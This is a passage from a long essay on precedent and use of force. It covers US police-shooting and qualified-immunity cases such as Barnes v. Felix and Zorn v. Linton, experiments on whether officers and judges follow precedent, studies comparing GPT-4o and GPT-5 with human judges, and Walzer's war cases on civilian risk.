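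It was fair to treat the cases differently, because a speeding car threatens other people in a way that a boy on a fence does not. But the Court could have cleared Scott under *Garner*'s own terms, since the speeding driver arguably posed a significant threat of serious injury. Instead, it narrowed *Garner* from an apparent rule for all deadly force to one application of a general balancing test, which left officers and judges with more freedom and less guidance.

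In *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), the police stopped Donald Rickard because one of his headlights was out. Justice Elena Kagan retold what followed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). Rickard fled for more than five minutes, sometimes at over 100 miles per hour, with up to six police cars behind him. He hit one of them and nearly stopped, but kept spinning his wheels and then reversed. An officer fired into the car. Rickard's daughter argued that the chase was already over, but the justices thought a reasonable officer would have expected him to flee again.

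*Plumhoff* extended *Scott* from ramming a car at high speed to shooting into one that had almost stopped. The chase linked the two cases because it had just shown how Rickard, the driver, would behave on an open road.

### *Barnes v. Felix* and the two-second rule

On 28 April 2016, deputy Roberto Felix stopped a Toyota on a toll road outside Houston over unpaid tolls. Ashtian Barnes, 24, was driving the car, which his girlfriend had rented. He was on his way to collect her daughter from day care, according to Howe in *Supreme Court revives excessive force suit against officer in deadly Houston-area traffic stop*. Barnes had no licence with him and rummaged through some papers. Felix told him to stop digging around, said he smelled marijuana, and ordered him out of the car.

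Barnes opened the door but restarted the engine. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and twice shouted at him not to move. Felix's head was above the roof, so he could not see inside. He fired two shots into the car, the first two seconds after he jumped. Barnes managed to stop the car, and was dead by the time other officers arrived.

His mother sued. At the time, the Fifth Circuit had a "moment-of-threat" rule, under which judges asked only whether the officer was in danger at the moment that led him to shoot. Felix won because he was clinging to a moving car and was therefore in danger. The trial judge said that a fuller examination might have helped, but that precedent bound him to look only at those two seconds. In 2024 Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote the appeal decision upholding this result, along with a separate opinion criticising the rule. He wrote that he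 would have found the shooting unreasonable if he had been free to consider everything that happened.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule in May 2025. Kagan wrote that judges must consider "the totality of the circumstances", a phrase from *Garner* and *Graham*, and that this inquiry has no time limit. Earlier events can make an ambiguous movement look threatening or innocent, so considering them may help either side, as it helped the police in *Plumhoff*. In an earlier case, the Fifth Circuit had acknowledged the Court's test and then said it had "narrowed" that test for deadly force, which a lower court has no power to do.

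Felix defended the rule differently, arguing that it only kept judges from asking whether an officer's own mistake had created the need to shoot, and that an officer who makes a mistake does not lose his right to defend himself. The justices declined to decide whether it matters that an officer created the danger, because the lower courts had never considered the question. They also left open whether it mattered that Felix had stepped onto the doorsill.

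Whether courts should consider an officer's role in creating the danger is important because in many shootings the officer has stepped in front of a car or reached into one. Before *Barnes*, the courts of appeals disagreed. The Sixth Circuit, which includes Ohio, had said that force may be excessive if an officer unreasonably puts himself in harm's way. The Fourth, which includes Virginia, had held that his role in creating the danger was irrelevant. The same conduct could therefore count against an officer in Ohio but not in Virginia.

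Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote a concurrence, joined by three other justices, about the choices Felix faced. An officer who lets a driver go may endanger the public and encourage others to flee. A chase can be worse, and Kavanaugh cited a report that police chases killed more than 500 bystanders from 2017 through 2022. Shooting at the tyres often fails, and jumping onto the car is dangerous. He concluded that the officer had no particularly good option. His concurrence could persuade the judges who took the case back, but only the opinion of the Court bound them.

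### What the Fifth Circuit did next

On 18 September 2025 the same panel ruled for Felix again. In *Barnes v. Felix*, Higginbotham (2025) now held that the shooting was reasonable in all the circumstances, relying heavily on Kavanaugh. He reasoned that Barnes might have started a high-speed chase in rush hour if he had got away, and that the car might have injured Felix if Felix had stayed on the road. He thought it reasonable for Felix to step onto the doorsill, where he could at least hang on and order Barnes to stop. Higginbotham therefore did not need to decide what would follow if an officer's jump were unreasonable.

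Higginbotham also borrowed a sentence from *Plumhoff*, where the Court had said that a reasonable officer would think Rickard "intent on resuming" his flight, and that Rickard would "again pose a deadly threat" to others. When Higginbotham applied the sentence to Barnes, he replaced "resuming" and "again" with ellipses. Neither word fit Barnes, who had not led anyone on a chase that he could resume. But the missing words mark the main difference between the drivers. Rickard had already endangered other people for five minutes, while Barnes's car had been moving for a few seconds. A judge could have distinguished *Plumhoff* on this ground.

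Higginbotham also changed his choice of facts. In 2024 he called Barnes an "unarmed black man", in a passage that Howe quotes. In 2025 he recorded in a footnote that investigators had found a loaded handgun under the driver's seat. The gun could not justify Felix's shots, because the test depends on what the officer knew and Felix had not known about it, but it may still affect how later readers see the case.

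The lawyers for Barnes's mother asked the Supreme Court to take the case a second time. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Fomby and Fomby (2026) complained that the panel had decided the case without full written arguments, although both sides had advised against deciding it at that stage. They pointed out that one judge had reached opposite conclusions when nothing in the case had changed. The facts were the same, but in the meantime four justices had explained how seriously they took a driver's flight. They also claimed that the panel had in effect let police shoot any driver who might flee. The opinion is narrower than that, since it lists several circumstances, but its reasoning would fit a great many traffic stops.

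On 27 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) refused to hear the case. Such a refusal is not a ruling on whether the lower court was right, though the National Police Association (2026) welcomed it as confirmation that Felix had acted lawfully. The justices have still not decided whether it matters that an officer created the danger.

A later Texas case also involved danger that the police had created. Felipe Gallegos, a Houston officer, shot and killed Dennis Tuttle and Rhogena Nicholas during a no-knock raid on their home in 2019. Another officer had lied to get the search warrant, and the couple were not selling heroin. In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit granted Gallegos qualified immunity in *Nicholas v. Gallegos* (Clement, 2026). Roebuck (2026) reports that he won because he reasonably believed he was carrying out a lawful warrant when the shooting began. Reason (2026) objected that physical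 evidence contradicted his account of why he fired.

### Qualified immunity

A family can persuade a court that a shooting was unreasonable and still lose. Under qualified immunity, an official owes no damages unless he violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. The Supreme Court developed this doctrine, which does not appear in Section 1983. In practice, the family usually has to find an earlier case with closely similar facts in which a court ruled against the officer.

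According to the Ninth Circuit's *9.41 Qualified Immunity*, a commentary for trial judges in the western states, an earlier case need not match the present one exactly to establish a right, but existing precedent must have put the question beyond debate. That precedent must come from the Supreme Court or the judge's own circuit, or else reflect a consensus of courts elsewhere. Judges may combine several precedents to establish a right. In the Ninth Circuit, for example, precedent now establishes that an officer who has shot a suspect to the ground may not keep shooting without checking whether the suspect is still a threat.

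Two rulings from 2024 show how much depends on how closely a court thinks a new case resembles an earlier one. In *Drummond* (2003), the Ninth Circuit had ruled against officers who kept their weight on the neck and torso of a handcuffed, mentally ill man while he begged for air. In *Spencer v. Pew*, an officer had knelt on the back and neck of a handcuffed man, and the court found *Drummond* similar enough to have given the officer fair warning that this was unlawful. In *Perez v. City of Fresno*, officers had pressed down on a board on top of a man lying face down. The court found the case materially different from *Drummond* because a paramedic had told the officers to do this so that the man could be taken to hospital.

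The paramedic's order is a good reason to blame the officers less, because they might reasonably have trusted medical advice, but it did not reduce the danger of a man being unable to breathe under a board. A user who searched the library for similar dangers would therefore group all three cases together, but *Perez* would be separate if the user searched for similar blame. The judges compared the cases by blame because immunity depends on what an officer could have known.

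In March 2026, the Supreme Court required a close match between a precedent and the case before it. Sergeant Jacob Zorn had used a painful wristlock to remove Shela Linton from a 2015 sit-in at the Vermont capitol. An appeals court had relied on its own 2004 decision about the gratuitous use of a rear wristlock on a passively resisting protester. By six votes to three, the justices found no earlier decision against a "routine" wristlock after a verbal warning, according to SCOTUSblog's *Zorn v. Linton* (2026).

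The majority in *Zorn v. Linton* called Linton a "resistant protester", while Sotomayor (2026), dissenting, described her as nonviolent and peaceful. Each description makes a different answer about how the 2004 case bears on hers look natural. The majority's answer was probably the less natural one, since the protester in the 2004 case had also resisted passively.

The requirement has an exception for conduct so obviously unlawful that no precedent is necessary, but judges rarely apply it. In *Jessop v. City of Fresno* (2019), the plaintiffs accused police officers of stealing property seized under a warrant. The Ninth Circuit said the officers should have known that stealing was morally wrong, but it granted them immunity from damages because no case had clearly established that such a theft violates the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures.

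### Fair notice and split-second decisions

Defenders of immunity argue first from fair notice. It seems unjust to make an officer pay damages for breaking a rule that no court had yet announced, and the reply that he should have foreseen the ruling is less convincing when judges disagree. Higginbotham's two opinions in *Barnes* strengthen this argument, because if an experienced judge can find the same shooting unreasonable one year and reasonable the next, a deputy hanging from a moving car can hardly know the answer.

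Defenders of qualified immunity also point to the speed of police decisions. They argue that officers who fear a lawsuit may hesitate and die, or may let a dangerous suspect go. The Supreme Court has said that immunity gives officers "breathing room" for reasonable mistakes and protects everyone except the plainly incompetent and those who knowingly break the law.

Critics answer that *Graham* already allows for split-second decisions when a court asks whether force was reasonable, so immunity gives the officer a second allowance for the same pressure. Immunity also covers decisions that nobody made in a hurry, such as the alleged thefts in *Jessop*. A precedent such as a wristlock case from 2004 also gives little notice to officers who have never heard of it, and Joanna Schwartz's study of police training casts doubt on whether officers learn the facts of individual cases at all.

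If an officer had no notice that his conduct was unlawful, a court has good reason to spare him from paying damages. It has less reason to leave the lawfulness of that conduct undecided, because it can declare the practice unlawful for the future and still excuse him.

### How a court can decide a case and leave no precedent

In *Saucier v. Katz* (2001), the Supreme Court required judges to decide whether an official had violated the Constitution before asking whether the right was clearly established. In *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), a case about a warrantless search, the Court made that sequence optional. A judge may now dismiss a claim because no earlier case was similar enough, without deciding whether the conduct was lawful.

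In 2010 a Texas state trooper, Chadrin Mullenix, fired six shots from a bridge at a car that was fleeing from the police. He killed the driver, who had threatened by telephone to shoot officers, just before the car reached spikes that the police had laid to stop it. In *Mullenix v. Luna* (2015) the Supreme Court gave him immunity without deciding whether the shots were constitutional. If another trooper had fired from another bridge the following week, his victim's family would have needed some other precedent to establish that he was wrong, and a judge could have dismissed their case in the same way. *Zorn* had the same effect for wristlocks because, as Ryan (2026) notes in *From the United States Supreme Court*, the justices did not address whether Zorn's force was reasonable.

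There are reasonable arguments for the choice that *Pearson* gave judges. Skipping the constitutional question saves work when the answer would not change the result. The lawyers may also have argued that question badly, or the facts may be so unusual that a ruling would not help in later cases. Because a careless precedent binds other judges, it may be safer to leave the question open than to answer it badly.

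Judges can still choose to set a precedent by deciding the constitutional question. In *Olson v. County of Grant* (2025), an Oregon prosecutor searched a woman's phone data without a warrant or her consent. The Ninth Circuit gave him immunity but ruled that the search was unlawful, saying it was important "to lay down a marker for future cases". The next prosecutor who does this in the circuit cannot claim that the law was unclear. In *Barnes*, the Fifth Circuit also decided the constitutional question, but it ruled for the officer and so gave later judges a precedent for allowing a shooting.

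A ruling can also fail to become a precedent because the judges do not publish it. Under the Fifth Circuit's rules, an unpublished opinion decides the case but generally does not bind later panels. The court's August 2026 opinion on the killing of Timothy Randall, whom a sergeant shot during a traffic stop, is marked unpublished on its first page (Fifth Circuit, 2026).

Jonathan Granado, a Texas policeman, shot and killed Estevan Ramirez in 2021 as Ramirez fled from officers. A trial judge found the shooting reasonable, but on 10 December 2025 the Fifth Circuit (2025) reversed that decision and sent the case back in an unpublished opinion. Twenty days later the court reissued the opinion as a published one, which made the ruling a precedent. The two judges in the majority had wanted to leave it unpublished, but the rules require publication unless every judge on the panel agrees not to publish,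 and the Fifth Circuit explained that the dissenting judge had asked for publication.

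## Do people and language models use the precedents available to them?

The Fifth Circuit's published ruling on the death of Estevan Ramirez can guide another officer only if he has heard of it and thinks of it while a suspect is running away. Even a judge with a precedent in front of her may decide the case on other grounds. Researchers have studied what officers learn about past cases, whether people notice that an old case applies, and whether a precedent changes the verdicts of judges who have just read it.

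### What police officers are taught

When courts grant qualified immunity, they assume that officers learn what is unlawful from earlier cases with similar facts. In *Qualified Immunity's Boldest Lie* (2021), Schwartz tested this assumption by reading hundreds of use-of-force policies, training outlines and other materials for police in California. She found that departments regularly told officers about *Garner* and *Graham*, the Supreme Court decisions that set the general standards, but rarely mentioned later decisions that applied those standards to particular facts. More than three-quarters of the 329 training outlines she reviewed cited no such later decision.

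Outlines that did cite a court case used it to support a general point, for example that an officer need not use the least force possible if the force is reasonable. A recruit would probably learn the point but not who had been hurt or why the court ruled as it did. City and district attorneys did not appear to teach officers the facts of decided cases either. A few email newsletters described court decisions, but their coverage was patchy and nobody had to read them.

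Trainers did give officers hypothetical scenarios and ask whether force would be appropriate, though nothing in the outlines indicated that the scenarios came from court decisions. An officer who works through a scenario gets some practice in judgment, and his trainer can correct him on the spot. But an invented scenario has only the trainer's authority behind it, and if the trainer is too lenient, nobody outside the classroom may find out. In a decided case, lawyers for both sides have argued about the facts and a judge has given reasons.

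Schwartz doubts that better teaching would solve the problem. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of decisions could establish the law on force for a California officer, and no academy has time to teach them all. She also sees no reason to think that an officer in a fast and frightening encounter would compare it with cases he once studied. She quotes a federal judge in New Mexico who found it incredible that an officer approaching a suspect would ask whether the facts were "anything like the facts in York v. City of Las Cruces".

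Her evidence is stronger on what officers are taught than on what they remember. A training outline doesn't include everything an instructor says, and officers probably hear about local shootings from each other. California may also differ from other states. But American police already have a large public collection of judged cases on force, and the departments in her study mostly didn't use it in training. A soldier with seven seconds to decide about a car couldn't consult such a collection, so it would be more useful to people with time to read, such as the officers who write his orders and the board that reviews the shooting.

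### Doctors and their own stories

People who never read a published precedent may still reason from cases they remember. Jonsen and Toulmin believed that everyday moral reasoning works this way, and offered their experience on the National Commission as evidence. Braunack-Mayer (2001), in *Casuistry as bioethical method*, objected that the commissioners were a select group of experts working on problems that most people never face. Readers also have only Jonsen and Toulmin's account of how the commissioners reasoned. She therefore interviewed ordinary family doctors in South Australia.

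She invited participants through a newsletter sent to about 1,000 doctors. Eighteen responded, and she interviewed fifteen of them in the first half of 1993. She asked each doctor to describe an ethical problem from work, then asked who was involved, where and when it happened, and what the doctor would have done if the situation had been different. Two transcripts were too poor to use, so her analysis covers thirteen doctors.

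The doctors thought that experience had taught them how to handle such problems. One 57-year-old said that a doctor picks up the art of medicine only with experience, much as Aristotle said of practical wisdom. The doctors used "experience" to mean particular events, and they compared stories from their own lives with the problem they were discussing. Braunack-Mayer calls this a homespun casuistry, though the doctors often lacked a paradigm case.

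A doctor without a paradigm case can compare tonight's patient with one he saw ten years ago, but the comparison helps little if he is unsure whether he treated the earlier patient well. Jonsen recommended that hospital ethicists use public cases, such as that of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state whose father went to court for permission to have her respirator removed. Lawyers, doctors and theologians had argued for years about her case but never about the family doctors' private stories. A sergeant who reasons from the shootings he remembers has the same difficulty, especially if no one ever reviewed them.

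The thirteen doctors who volunteered cannot represent their profession. The interview questions also encouraged storytelling, because they covered who, where and when, much like the casuists' own list of circumstances. The absence of paradigm cases is therefore more informative than the stories, since the questions did not discourage doctors from naming a clear case. But the doctors were explaining old decisions to a researcher, and they may have reasoned differently when they made them.

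### Noticing that an old case applies

In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied how people come to use an earlier case. They asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. About one student in ten found this solution without help.

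Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but the enemy has laid mines on them that only a large force would set off. The general splits his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive at the same time. When the experimenters told students that the story might help with the tumour, about 75% found the solution. Without the hint, only about 30% did.

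Most of the students could use the story once they knew it was relevant, but many did not see that themselves. The story was about a fortress and the problem was about a stomach, so the connection was easy to miss. In the same way, a soldier who has studied the baker's death will probably think of it at another unlit sign, but he may not think of it when a deaf farmer doesn't respond to a shouted order. The board's reason in the baker's case, that the driver had no fair chance to understand, applies to the farmer too.

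Gick and Holyoak found a partial remedy in a second paper, from 1983. Students who compared two stories with the same kind of solution were more likely to apply it to the tumour problem without a hint, particularly if they had described well what the stories had in common. This supports the casuists' habit of teaching cases in series. It also gives some support to the police trainers, because the students seem to have learned a general idea from the two stories, and a standard taught through several scenarios might work similarly.

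The percentages from the tumour puzzle cannot be applied to soldiers or police, because the puzzle has a neat answer that people recognise when they see it, and decisions about lethal force usually don't. Still, noticing a relevant case is hard enough that engineers have built systems to retrieve similar cases for people who would not have thought of them.

### A war-crimes appeal

In court, lawyers present a precedent to the judge and argue that it applies. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested whether the precedent affects the judge's decision. They gave about thirty US federal judges a full set of documents and 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal.

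The appeal came from a real case, which *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) describes in detail. Momčilo Perišić was Yugoslavia's highest-ranking general for much of the Bosnian War. He organised weapons and personnel for the Bosnian Serb army, knowing that it was committing war crimes. In 2011 a United Nations court, the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia, convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. Its appeals judges reversed the conviction in 2013. They held that the aid had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes, and that Perišić had directed his at the general war effort. Less than a year later, another panel of appeals judges rejected that requirement in *Šainović*.

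The researchers invented a defendant who had done what Perišić did. Each judge read the arguments of both sides, the agreed facts, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one randomly assigned precedent. Some judges received *Šainović*, which favoured upholding the conviction. Others received *Vasiljević*, an earlier decision that favoured reversal because it included "specifically directed" in its definition of aiding and abetting. The researchers also randomly described the defendant as either a hateful Serb nationalist or a conciliatory Croat who regretted what had happened. Neither description had any legal bearing on his guilt.

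The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld the nationalist's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other man's. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and did not mention the defendant's character. A case library containing those opinions would store reasons that apparently had little to do with the verdicts.

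But the judges may have had good reasons for giving these precedents little weight. The definition in *Vasiljević* was not part of the holding, and a judge could distinguish *Šainović* because the defendant there belonged to the same organisation as the men who committed the crimes. The sample was also so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

### The same appeal in seven countries

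*Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States, recruited at professional training seminars. It added a strong precedent in every country except the United States, where data collection had already finished. The precedent was the tribunal's real decision to acquit Perišić, with the name and the army changed. Judges who received it read that the same court had already acquitted a man for the same conduct.

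Judges who read this strong precedent upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges who read *Šainović*. Among judges who read *Vasiljević*, the difference was five points. Both differences could easily have arisen by chance. Judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction nine points less often than the unsympathetic defendant's, a difference that is less likely to be due to chance but still could be.

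After the verdict, the judges chose a prison sentence. The instructions for this task included an example of 10, 25 or 40 years, again assigned at random, and judges who saw a longer example tended to give a longer sentence. This tendency was weak but very unlikely to be due to chance. An arbitrary number in the instructions thus influenced the judges more clearly than a decision by the court they were supposed to be sitting on.

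Spamann and colleagues conclude that precedent has little effect on decisions, or at least not much more than sympathy has. A small effect fits their data best, but a larger one is also possible. At the upper end of their 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, the odds of upholding the conviction are four times as high under *Šainović* as under the strong precedent for acquittal. If 85 percent of the *Šainović* group upheld the conviction, about 59 percent of the other group would, a difference that would matter a good deal to a defendant. At the lower end, the conviction is slightly more likely to be upheld under the precedent for acquittal.

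Judges in India and the United States are supposed to follow precedent, but they did not respond to it more than judges in the other countries. American judges upheld the conviction more often after reading *Vasiljević* than after reading *Šainović*, the reverse of what the precedents would suggest. Every Indian judge who received the strong precedent for acquittal upheld the conviction. There were only 29 American and 42 Indian judges, so both results are uncertain. Across all countries, judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons seemed to respond to it about twice as strongly as the whole sample, but this may also be chance.

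Outside the laboratory, precedent does decide some cases. Spamann and colleagues cite the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, which American courts have followed even where they had earlier decided the other way. They attribute this partly to the threat of reversal and partly to a shared understanding of what the ruling stands for. In *Barnes*, Judge Higginbotham at first ruled for the deputy under a circuit rule that he thought was wrong. Judges in the experiment had no higher court to answer to and no colleagues who had agreed on how to read the precedent.

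The 2015 ruling cited more than 100 precedents, none directly on point. Spamann and colleagues suspect that precedents have little effect when judges use them this way to support an answer to a new question. If so, this is a problem for the storage view's claim about new situations. A review board could cite a dozen old checkpoint cases in its report on a new kind of vehicle and still have decided mainly on other grounds.

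### The Chinese judges

China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small number of officially edited Guiding Cases. In a 2004 survey of 130 judges in Guangdong province, about half said earlier cases barely influenced their decisions, and another tenth said earlier cases had no influence.

Liu and colleagues ran the war-crimes appeal in 2016 with 48 judges attending writing classes in Zhejiang province. The same judges supplied the Chinese part of the seven-country data. The table shows how many upheld the conviction.

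| Precedent | Unsympathetic defendant | Sympathetic defendant | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Šainović* (weakly against him) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 18 of 21 |
| *Vasiljević* (weakly for him) | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 14 of 17 |
| The disguised acquittal (strongly for him) | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 10 |

The two weak precedents made almost no difference, as in the United States. But only 40 percent of the judges who read the strong one upheld the conviction, compared with 86 percent of those who read *Šainović*. Liu and colleagues had expected an even larger effect. The judges spent 13 percent of their time on the precedent and 4 percent on the statute, and about two-thirds of them opened the precedent first. Only 14 of the 48 mentioned the precedent in their reasons, and six of those 14 said they would not follow it.

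The American judges wrote about a precedent that seems not to have influenced them. Most of the Chinese judges didn't mention a precedent, though it apparently did influence them. Judges in both countries gave the kind of reasons that are conventional in their legal system. If the reasons in a case library also follow convention, a later reader may learn mainly what a respectable opinion looks like.

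In China, ten judges read the strong precedent, and if two of them had voted the other way, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. China was also one of seven countries, and even if precedent had no effect in any of them, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that at least one would produce a result this striking. The effect may be real, since an acquittal on identical facts ought to influence people, but the experiment needs repeating with more judges.

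The strong precedent may also have helped the sympathetic man more than the other man. A judge who already wanted to acquit could treat it as permission, much as the insulted gentleman treated a lenient opinion from his confessor. This is only a possibility, because the table has just six judges in one cell and four in the other.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the American version of the appeal to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. Students who had taken part in the same experiment had behaved similarly, while the federal judges had done nearly the opposite.

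The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, describes some of the attempts. They asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another version, they told it to take sympathy into account. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary infers that this tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but a few failed prompts cannot establish that.

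Posner suggested another cause in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*. He argued that language models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions and have no access to what really moved the judges. The judges in the American experiment, for example, wrote about precedent but responded to sympathy. A model trained on such opinions would learn to treat precedent as decisive. Surveys suggest that most federal judges now use AI tools in some way, so this habit could in turn affect how courts decide cases.

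GPT-4o's decision matched the stored cases, but that may not show that it used them well. Posner and Saran used the American version, in which both precedents were weak. A careful lawyer might have set *Vasiljević* aside because its definition was not part of the holding. If GPT-4o decided the appeal on that definition, it followed the precedent without properly weighing its authority. A better test would include both strong and weak precedents and check whether the model responds more to the strong ones.

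The comparison with human judges is also uneven. Spamann and his colleagues chose international criminal law partly because the judges would not know it, and only one of the Chinese judges reported any knowledge of the subject. GPT-4o's training data, however, probably contained the tribunal's published judgments, including the real acquittal. Repeated runs of one model also don't sample different decision-makers, as a group of judges does, so GPT-4o's consistency is little evidence of whether other models would agree.

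In every version of the war-crimes experiment, the researchers chose the precedent and the lawyers' briefs explained how it applied. Like Gick and Holyoak's students after the hint, the judges and GPT-4o were told which earlier example to consider. Someone using a real library of lethal-force cases would have to find the precedent first, and might find several that support different conclusions.

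Posner and Saran's next study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), turned to the question of which state's law governs an accident claim. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry* describes the case, in which a driver injures a friend in an accident while giving him a lift. Under a typical rule, the court applies the law of the state where the accident happened, while under a typical standard the judge weighs each state's connection with the people and events. The researchers varied whether the court had a rule or a standard, how sympathetic the parties were and where the accident happened. They compared GPT-5 with 61 US federal judges from an earlier experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann.

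GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time. The human judges were inconsistent, and some made plain mistakes of fact or law. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, though this may be chance. The researchers counted every departure from the law as an error, but acknowledged that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it gives her, so GPT-5's perfect score is more impressive under the rule. The study is also better evidence about applying stated law than about comparing cases. Proportionality has no comparable rule to apply, and even experts disagree about it.

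### Bias or judgment?

A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, noted that the judges' behaviour could show either their fallibility or their superior wisdom. If they were fallible, they decided partly by how much they liked the defendant and then wrote legal reasons for the decision. A defendant's regret may properly shorten his sentence, but it cannot change whether he helped an army commit war crimes years earlier. His nationality should affect neither. A military review board would make the same mistake if it excused a shooting because the dead driver had been rude to patrols.

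Posner and Saran lean toward the other reading. They think experienced judges know when following precedent strictly would produce an unjust result, and that being able to depart from it is part of what makes them good at the job. They point out that GPT-4o decided like the students, and Posner asked his audience in April, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people think professional judges are better at judging than students are, so GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than the professionals.

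Professionals can be better than students overall and still be worse in one respect. An experienced driver is safer than a learner, but he may check his mirrors less often. Showing that the judges were wise to depart from precedent would therefore require evidence that they did so in the right cases. The war-crimes appeal provides little such evidence, because the departures correlated with the defendant's nationality and manner.

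Some of the judges may have had a better reason than they wrote down. The legal question was whether the defendant had directed his aid at the crimes, and a judge might have taken the defendant's hatred of the other side as a sign of what he meant to support. Other judges could have examined that argument about evidence if anyone had stated it. But the briefs treated the facts as agreed, and the American judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's character.

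The true gap is probably smaller than 45 points. In an extension of the study to 299 judges, the difference between the two defendants fell to nine points. Small experiments with striking results often exaggerate the effect, and judges in the other countries may have cared less about the defendant's character. Anyone who cites the American experiment to condemn or praise judges for following sympathy should give more weight to the larger sample.

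These experiments test the practice view only indirectly. Experience with cases did not make the judges more responsive to precedent or protect them from irrelevant influences, a result that resembles the casuists' failure over the insulted gentleman. But the judges were deciding an unfamiliar question about a fictional man, alone and in under an hour. A fairer test would give experienced reviewers and newcomers a series of checkpoint shootings, each with a precedent attached. Some shootings would differ from their precedent in a way that matters, such as a sign the driver could not read, and others only in the driver's nationality. A reviewer with practical wisdom would depart from the precedent in the first group and follow it in the second. The experimenters would have to decide beforehand which differences matter.

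## What judged cases does war supply?

Anyone who wanted to run such a test on soldiers, or build a library for them, would first need judged cases. American judges have been ruling on police shootings for forty years, but no court routinely reviews what soldiers do in battle. The cases from war come from philosophers who argue from history, judges in a small number of trials, and armies that have investigated their own mistakes.

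### Frank Richards and the cellars

The best-known collection of moral cases is Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer, an American political theorist who had campaigned against the Vietnam War, called the proper method of practical morality "casuistic in character" and made his argument through historical episodes from the Roman siege of Jerusalem to Hiroshima. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the book has been extraordinarily influential among philosophers, international lawyers and military practitioners.

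One of his cases comes from the memoir of Frank Richards, who served in the ranks in the First World War. Richards was helping to clear a French village. The safe way to clear a cellar was to throw bombs into it and look around afterwards, but some cellars had civilians in them, so the men shouted down first. At one cellar Richards and another soldier shouted twice and heard nothing. They were about to pull the pins when a young woman came up the steps. She and her family had been hiding there for days, too frightened to answer. If she had stayed silent, Richards wrote, "we would have innocently murdered them all".

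Walzer used the case to test the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic casuists first worked out in the Middle Ages. The doctrine allows a soldier to do something he foresees will kill civilians if it is a legitimate act of war and its direct effect is acceptable, such as the death of enemy soldiers. He must aim only at that effect, so that the civilian deaths are neither his goal nor his means, and the effect must be important enough to compensate for those deaths.

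Richards could have met all these conditions without shouting. German soldiers were using many of the cellars, he had no wish to kill civilians, and bombing without warning would have been safer for him and captured the village sooner. Yet Walzer thought Richards was plainly right to shout, and concluded that the doctrine was too easy to satisfy. He added a requirement that the soldier try to reduce the harm he foresees, "accepting costs to himself". Richards accepted such a risk by shouting, because any Germans in the cellar could have come out firing. Walzer called what soldiers owe to civilians "due care".

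Walzer then used other cases to work out how much risk soldiers must accept. According to a British journalist, American troops in Korea who came under fire would halt and call in tanks, artillery and aircraft, which killed many civilians. Walzer thought they should have sent out a patrol first. Free French pilots who bombed factories in occupied France flew very low, which was dangerous but made their bombs more accurate. In 1943 Norwegian commandos attacked the heavy water plant at Vemork, which the Germans needed for atomic research, partly because a bombing raid was more likely to injure civilians. Walzer reports that 34 men had died in an earlier attempt. When American planes later bombed the plant, they killed 22 Norwegian civilians.

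Walzer concluded from these cases that the duty to accept risk ends roughly where more risk would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. This limit is vague, but it is more useful than "due care" alone because an officer can compare his own plan with the low flight and the commando raid.

Asa Kasher, a philosopher who helped write the Israeli army's code of ethics, and Amos Yadlin, a general, reached a different conclusion about the same problem. They argued in 2005 that a state should put its own soldiers' lives before those of civilians who live near terrorists in territory it does not control. Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit rejected this argument in 2009. Kasher and Yadlin could admire Richards for shouting and still deny that he had to, so the disagreement is about whether his case obliges the next soldier to do the same.

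Walzer also presented his cases more for argument than for reference. He admitted that he had to "abridge their ambiguities" to make them exemplary, and suggested that readers who disputed his facts could treat the cases as invented. He did not know whether the journalist had been fair to the Americans in Korea. He relied heavily on the Second World War in Europe, his paradigm of a justified struggle. An invented case can support a moral principle, but a commander who uses a case to predict what a patrol can achieve needs its facts to be right.

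### Targeted killing

In a 2006 preface to his book, Walzer wrote that the world urgently needed a theory of just and unjust force short of war. Christian Braun took up that subject in *Limited Force and the Fight for the Just War Tradition* (2023). He wanted to recover an older casuistry, based on Thomas Aquinas, and apply it to problems such as targeted killing, in which a state kills a particular person it has chosen, often from the air.

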